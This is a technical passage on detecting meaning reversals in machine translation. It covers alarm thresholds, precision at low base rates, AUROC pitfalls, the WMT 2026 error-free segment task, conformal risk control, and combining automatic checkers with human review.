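A developer turns a score or a checker into an alarm by choosing a threshold above which a segment goes to a human translator. The best threshold depends on how rare reversals are and how many segments the translators have time to read.

### Most alarms will be false

Suppose a system translates 10,000 segments and reverses the meaning of 20. A detector catches 90% of reversals and wrongly flags 5% of the other segments. It finds 18 of the 20 but also raises 499 false alarms, so only 3.5% of its 517 alarms are real. This share is the detector's precision. If $\pi$ is the base rate, $s$ the share of reversals the detector catches and $f$ the share of other segments it flags, then

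$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The same detector looks far better on test data with more errors. The table keeps $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 5%.

| Base rate | Where it comes from | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | the example above | 3.5% |
| 0.3% | low estimate for reversed negations | 5% |
| 1.4% | high estimate for reversed negations | 20% |
| 28% | critical errors in WMT 2021 | 88% |
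| 50% | critical errors in SynCED-EnDe | 95% |

For half the alarms in the example to be real, the detector could raise only 18 false alarms among the 9,980 other segments. That is a false alarm rate of about 0.18%, roughly 28 times lower than 5%.

A precision of 3.5% can still be useful. A translator who reads the 517 flagged segments finds 18 reversals, while one who reads 517 segments at random finds about one. Reading 29 segments per reversal may be a good use of time for medicine leaflets, but probably isn't for hotel reviews. A developer deciding whether to lower the threshold further should look at the segments just below it, because they are less likely to contain a reversal than the average flagged segment.

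### What correlation and AUROC can hide

Developers often choose a score by its correlation with human quality ratings, but rare errors hardly affect that correlation. Suppose 20 of 10,000 segments are reversals. People rate each reversal at 10, but the score gives each one 85. On the other 9,980 segments, the score matches the human ratings exactly, and those ratings have a mean of 85 and a standard deviation of 10. The correlation over all 10,000 segments is still 0.95, even though the score misses every reversal.

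A crude measure can correlate fairly well with human ratings. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, quotes results from WMT's 2026 task on predicting those ratings. The task calculates segment-level correlation from differences between pairs of translations. chrF, which counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, scored 0.60, while xCOMET-XXL, the trained error detector, scored 0.54. Yet deleting "not" from a long sentence changes only a few characters, so it would barely lower the chrF score.

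An AUROC computed over all errors has the same weakness. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 segments contain errors, including the 20 reversals. If a score separates the other 480 errors from correct translations with an AUROC of 0.95 but does no better than chance on the reversals, its overall AUROC is still 0.93.

Even when AUROC is measured on reversals alone, a high value can still mean too many false alarms. If the scores of reversals and of other segments follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with 90% recall and 5% false alarms has an AUROC of 0.98. Reducing false alarms to 0.18% at the same recall would require an AUROC of about 0.998. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that would send thousands of segments to a translator.

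### Tests that measure reversals directly

A more useful figure is the share of reversals the alarm catches within a fixed review budget. If translators can read 2% of the segments, the developer finds the threshold that flags 2% of ordinary traffic, which needs no labels, then applies it to a separate set of labelled reversals. When many segments have the same score, the budget may run out partway through a group of ties. Semantic entropy from ten samples, for example, may be 0 for most segments. The developer can break ties at random and average the results over several runs.

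Measuring the false-alarm rate takes more data than measuring recall. At a rate of 0.18%, 1,000 correct segments would produce about two false alarms, too few to measure the rate. The developer can run the alarm on 10,000 or more ordinary segments, but someone must then read the flagged ones, because at such a low false-alarm rate about half of them may be real reversals.

For each test sentence, the developer should check whether the reversal scores higher than the harmless edit. A score that ignores meaning will get about half of these comparisons right. Counting the harmless edits that exceed the threshold is also useful, because a detector can rank every pair correctly and still flag both versions.

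Evaluators should also break down results by form of reversal and by language. A recall of 90% on 100 reversals could mean that the detector caught 79 of 80 dropped negations but only 11 of 20 swapped roles. Each group needs enough examples for a precise result. Testing four forms in six translation directions, with 50 examples per combination, takes 1,200 reversals, so evaluators will have to construct most of them.

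Finally, the score may only be tracking length or rare words. A segment with five clauses has more places for a reversal than one with a single clause, so word count alone would rank reversals somewhat above chance. The developer should compute the AUROC of length alone and of word rarity alone, then compare each reversal only with correct translations of similar length and vocabulary. If the detector's AUROC drops from 0.80 to 0.55 in this comparison, most of its apparent performance came from length and vocabulary.

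### The WMT 2026 task on error-free segments

In 2026, WMT added a task that resembles setting an alarm threshold. Participants had to decide whether each translated segment was free of errors. Their systems could use the source and the translation but no human reference. The aim was to find segments that people can publish or use without further human work (WMT, 2026).

The correct labels came from WMT's human evaluation, in which annotators compare several translations of a source, mark the errors in each and score it. A segment counted as error-free if it scored at least 85 and had no marked errors. WMT ranked systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient and also planned to report precision and recall. The baselines were a version of COMET with a threshold, the data-filtering tool Bicleaner, and a rule that labels every segment as containing errors.

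The task is a poor test of a reversal alarm because it covers errors of every kind, including problems with style, register and local conventions, and failure to follow the instructions supplied with a text. Most segments that fail may have nothing to do with reversed meaning. *Hy-MT3* reports that, in 5,000 samples of real-world text, 56% of the translations by Tencent's previous model had at least one accuracy problem, as judged by other language models. If a similar system translated the 10,000 segments in the example, a perfect error detector would flag at least 5,600 of them. All 20 reversals would be flagged, but they would make up less than 0.4% of the flagged segments.

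The data also make it hard to extract results for reversals. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors in the human evaluation that WMT released. Each is marked minor or major, but the error-type field is always empty, so someone would have to read the major errors to find the reversals.

A translation labeled error-free may also still contain errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's annotations with those from a more thorough process that used highly skilled professional translators. WMT's annotations covered only 21% of the errors found by the thorough process, which covered 90% of WMT's. Many of the extra errors were subtle, so the gap for reversals may be much smaller. Labels based on a score threshold are also noisy. When ten professional annotators rated the same 651 translations for *Hy-MT3*, the standard deviation of the ratings for one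 translation averaged almost 16 points, so a translation with an average rating of 90 could easily get less than 85 from one annotator.

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, ran three separate checks with GPT-4.1-mini and called a segment error-free if no error remained after all three. The accuracy check received the source and the translation, while the fluency and consistency checks received only the translation. The reversed translation "Take this medicine with alcohol" is good English, so only the accuracy check is likely to catch it. A reversal alarm could therefore use the accuracy check alone and avoid false alarms about style. Kim and colleagues wrote before WMT released the human labels, so they don't report how accurate their checks were.

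Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, compared how performance changed with the threshold for two systems that had nearly the same AUROC on earlier data. One reached a slightly higher Matthews correlation at its best threshold, but its performance dropped quickly on either side. The other had a lower, broader peak. They preferred the broad peak because WMT's new way of collecting human judgements could shift the best threshold. WMT similarly warns participants not to apply its own cut-off to scores from other sources without checking. A reversal alarm faces such shifts whenever the translation model, the checker or the type of document changes. The developer should therefore plot recall and false alarms over a range of thresholds, and be wary if the alarm works well only at one exact threshold.

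The published WMT 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* quotes measure how well systems predict ratings, not how well they recognise error-free segments. Google's language model Gemini 3.6 Flash led the official entries with a segment-level correlation of 0.74, against 0.43 for an older COMET model that also works without a reference. The title of the organisers' overview paper, listed in the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, describes compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators". That would help developers who want to run a source check on every segment, though a good evaluator of overall quality can still miss reversals.

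### Setting the threshold from labelled reversals

A developer can use *conformal risk control* to set the threshold so that the alarm misses, on average, at most a chosen share of reversals, such as 10%. The method makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores or the quality of the detector, although a poor detector will need a very low threshold to meet the limit.

The developer collects $n$ labelled reversals, computes a score for each and counts how many fall below a possible threshold $\tau$. Call this number of misses $k(\tau)$. The method selects the highest threshold for which

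$$\frac{k(\tau)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit on the average miss rate. This is a special case of a rule in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which covers any bounded loss that never increases as the system becomes more cautious. Here the loss is 1 for a missed reversal and 0 for a caught one, and lowering the threshold can only reduce the misses.

The extra 1 in the numerator accounts for the next reversal, whose score the developer doesn't yet know. With nine labelled reversals and a limit of 10%, the condition allows none of them to be missed, so the threshold equals the lowest of the nine scores. If the next reversal comes from the same source as the other nine, each of the ten is equally likely to have the lowest score. The alarm misses the new one only if its score is the lowest, which happens at most one time in ten.

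With fewer than nine reversals, the method can meet a 10% limit only by flagging every segment. A limit of 5% needs at least 19 reversals, and a limit of 1% needs at least 99.

These minimum numbers give a weak guarantee, because the 10% is an average over many developers who each collect their own nine reversals. A developer who happens to collect nine easy reversals will set the threshold too high. The table shows how likely the true miss rate is to exceed 15% when the limit is 10%, and how many segments someone would have to read to find the reversals at a base rate of 0.2%. It assumes that no two scores are equal.

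| Labelled reversals | Misses allowed | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 15% | Segments to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 23% | 4,500 |
| 19 | 1 | 20% | 9,500 |
| 99 | 9 | 6% | 49,500 |
| 299 | 29 | under 1% | 149,500 |

About 100 natural reversals is therefore a sensible minimum for a 10% limit, and 300 would be much better. Small samples also make the threshold depend on one or two cases. If one of nine reversals is a confident error with a score near zero, the alarm must flag almost everything to catch it.

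Limiting the share of all segments that contain a missed reversal does not save developers the work of finding reversals. Every labelled segment counts towards such a limit, so a limit of 1% needs only 99 of them. But if only 0.2% of segments contain a reversal, a system with no alarm also meets that limit. Matching a detector that catches 90% of reversals would require a limit of 0.02%, which takes at least 4,999 labelled segments with no misses, and about ten of those segments would contain reversals.

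The guarantee also assumes that the labelled reversals resemble future ones. Constructed reversals generally don't, for the reasons given earlier, and a change of translation model or document type can break the assumption too. If translators look for natural reversals only among segments that the alarm already scores highly, they will collect ones that it detects easily, and the threshold will be too high. The reversals used to set the threshold, at least, should come from reading randomly chosen segments.

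The limit applies to the average over all reversals, so an alarm can meet it by catching nearly every dropped negation while missing most swapped roles. Setting a separate threshold for each type of reversal would prevent this but would require enough labelled examples of each. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) describes the same method in image segmentation, where it limits the average share of an object's pixels that software misses. A labelled reversal provides less information than a labelled image because it contributes a single hit or miss rather than many pixels.

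The basic method can't directly limit the share of alarms that are false, because lowering the threshold can move that share in either direction. The number of errors that remain after human review may also move in either direction. If a lower threshold sends translators twice as many segments, they may read less carefully and miss a reversal they would otherwise have caught. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a fix that replaces the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the threshold more cautious than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves that a guarantee needs only a stable method, roughly one whose result changes little when one more labelled example is added. For a reversal alarm, it is simpler to apply the basic method to the detector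 alone and measure the reviewers separately.

### Combining scores, a source check and human review

One way to arrange the parts is as follows:

1. Software computes a token-based score for every segment, preferably one that compares opposite meanings, such as the contrastive margin.
2. A source checker reads every segment and its translation and reports whether any clause reverses the source.
3. A slower, stronger checker examines the segments flagged in either step.
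4. A human translator reads the segments that the stronger checker also flags.
5. Someone regularly reads a random sample of the segments that the system released without review.

The source checker should run on every segment, because running it only on segments with high uncertainty would miss errors with low uncertainty. To save money, the developer could instead skip segments where a reversal would do little harm.

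Suppose the token-based score catches 60% of reversals, the source check catches 90%, and each wrongly flags 5% of other segments. If their errors are unrelated, the different ways of combining them give these results on the 10,000 segments.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Reversals found, of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Source check alone | 18.0 | 499 |
| Either one flags the segment | 19.2 | 973 |
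| Both flag the segment | 10.8 | 25 |

Requiring both flags removes most false alarms but also loses nearly half the reversals. The pipeline above instead sends every segment with either flag to the stronger checker, about 990 in total. If that checker keeps 95% of the reversals and 4% of the false alarms, the translator receives 57 segments, of which 18 contain a reversal. The source check alone finds the same number of reversals, but the translator would have to read about nine times as many segments.

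The result depends on the token-based score and the source check missing different reversals. If the score catches only reversals that the source check also catches, adding it produces 474 more false alarms and catches no additional reversals. A developer can test this by counting the labelled natural reversals that both miss. Suppose that out of 100 reversals, the score misses 40 and the source check misses 10. If the misses are unrelated, both will miss about four of the same reversals.

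If the score also misses nine of the ten errors that the source check missed, it adds almost nothing. Chance would produce nine or more shared misses about once in 1,000 tests. Six would be harder to interpret, because chance would produce six or more about 15% of the time. The developer should run the same test on the two checkers, for false alarms as well as misses. If the stronger checker flags the same harmless phrasings as the first, it will remove few of the 973 false alarms.

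Reading a random sample of released segments can reveal reversals that all the automatic parts miss, but the sample must be large. If 1,000 segments contain no reversal, the true share of reversals among released segments could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, which is above the 0.2% that the system started with. Lowering that limit to 0.02% takes about 15,000 segments without a reversal. A team can collect this sample over months, as long as the translation model stays the same.

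Human translators, the last part of the system, also make mistakes. If they recognise 80% of the reversals they receive, the pipeline stops 14.6 of the 20, and more than five reach readers. To measure this rate, the developer can occasionally place a known reversal among the segments for review. According to *REBEAL* (2026), WMT's organisers similarly insert deliberate errors to check whether annotators are paying attention, and researchers need to remove them before counting natural errors. In a translation service, the known reversals should be hard to distinguish from the others and few enough that translators don't start to expect them. The software also has to remove them before publication.

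### How people respond to the warnings

Whether an alarm helps depends partly on what it shows the person who must act on it. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with physicians, who decided in a simulation whether to show a patient machine-translated discharge instructions from an emergency department. The study compared two aids, an automatic quality estimate and a back-translation.

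The quality estimate improved the physicians' overall judgement of when to rely on a translation. The back-translation helped them detect more of the clinically harmful errors, which the quality estimate often missed. One likely reason is that a quality estimate gives the whole translation a single rating, while a back-translation lets a physician see that an instruction has lost its "not". The study covered harmful errors in general, so back-translation's advantage for reversals could be larger or smaller.

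This suggests that a reversal alarm should show the evidence along with the warning. The reviewer could see the suspect source clause, its translation and a back-translation, with the difference marked.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which annotators marked 1.6 translation errors per segment with AI assistance, compared with 0.5 without it, and agreed with each other more closely. The paper treats the increase as higher recall, but some of the extra marks may be mistakes that annotators accepted from the software, and this could also explain the closer agreement.

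The assistance also cut the annotation budget by 24%, because the software filtered out segments it marked as error-free before anyone read them. A reversal alarm would save time in the same way, but nobody would see the reversals it missed. A trial with human reviewers should therefore include reversals that the alarm misses as well as those it flags. It could then measure whether people with the alarm read unflagged segments less carefully than people without it.
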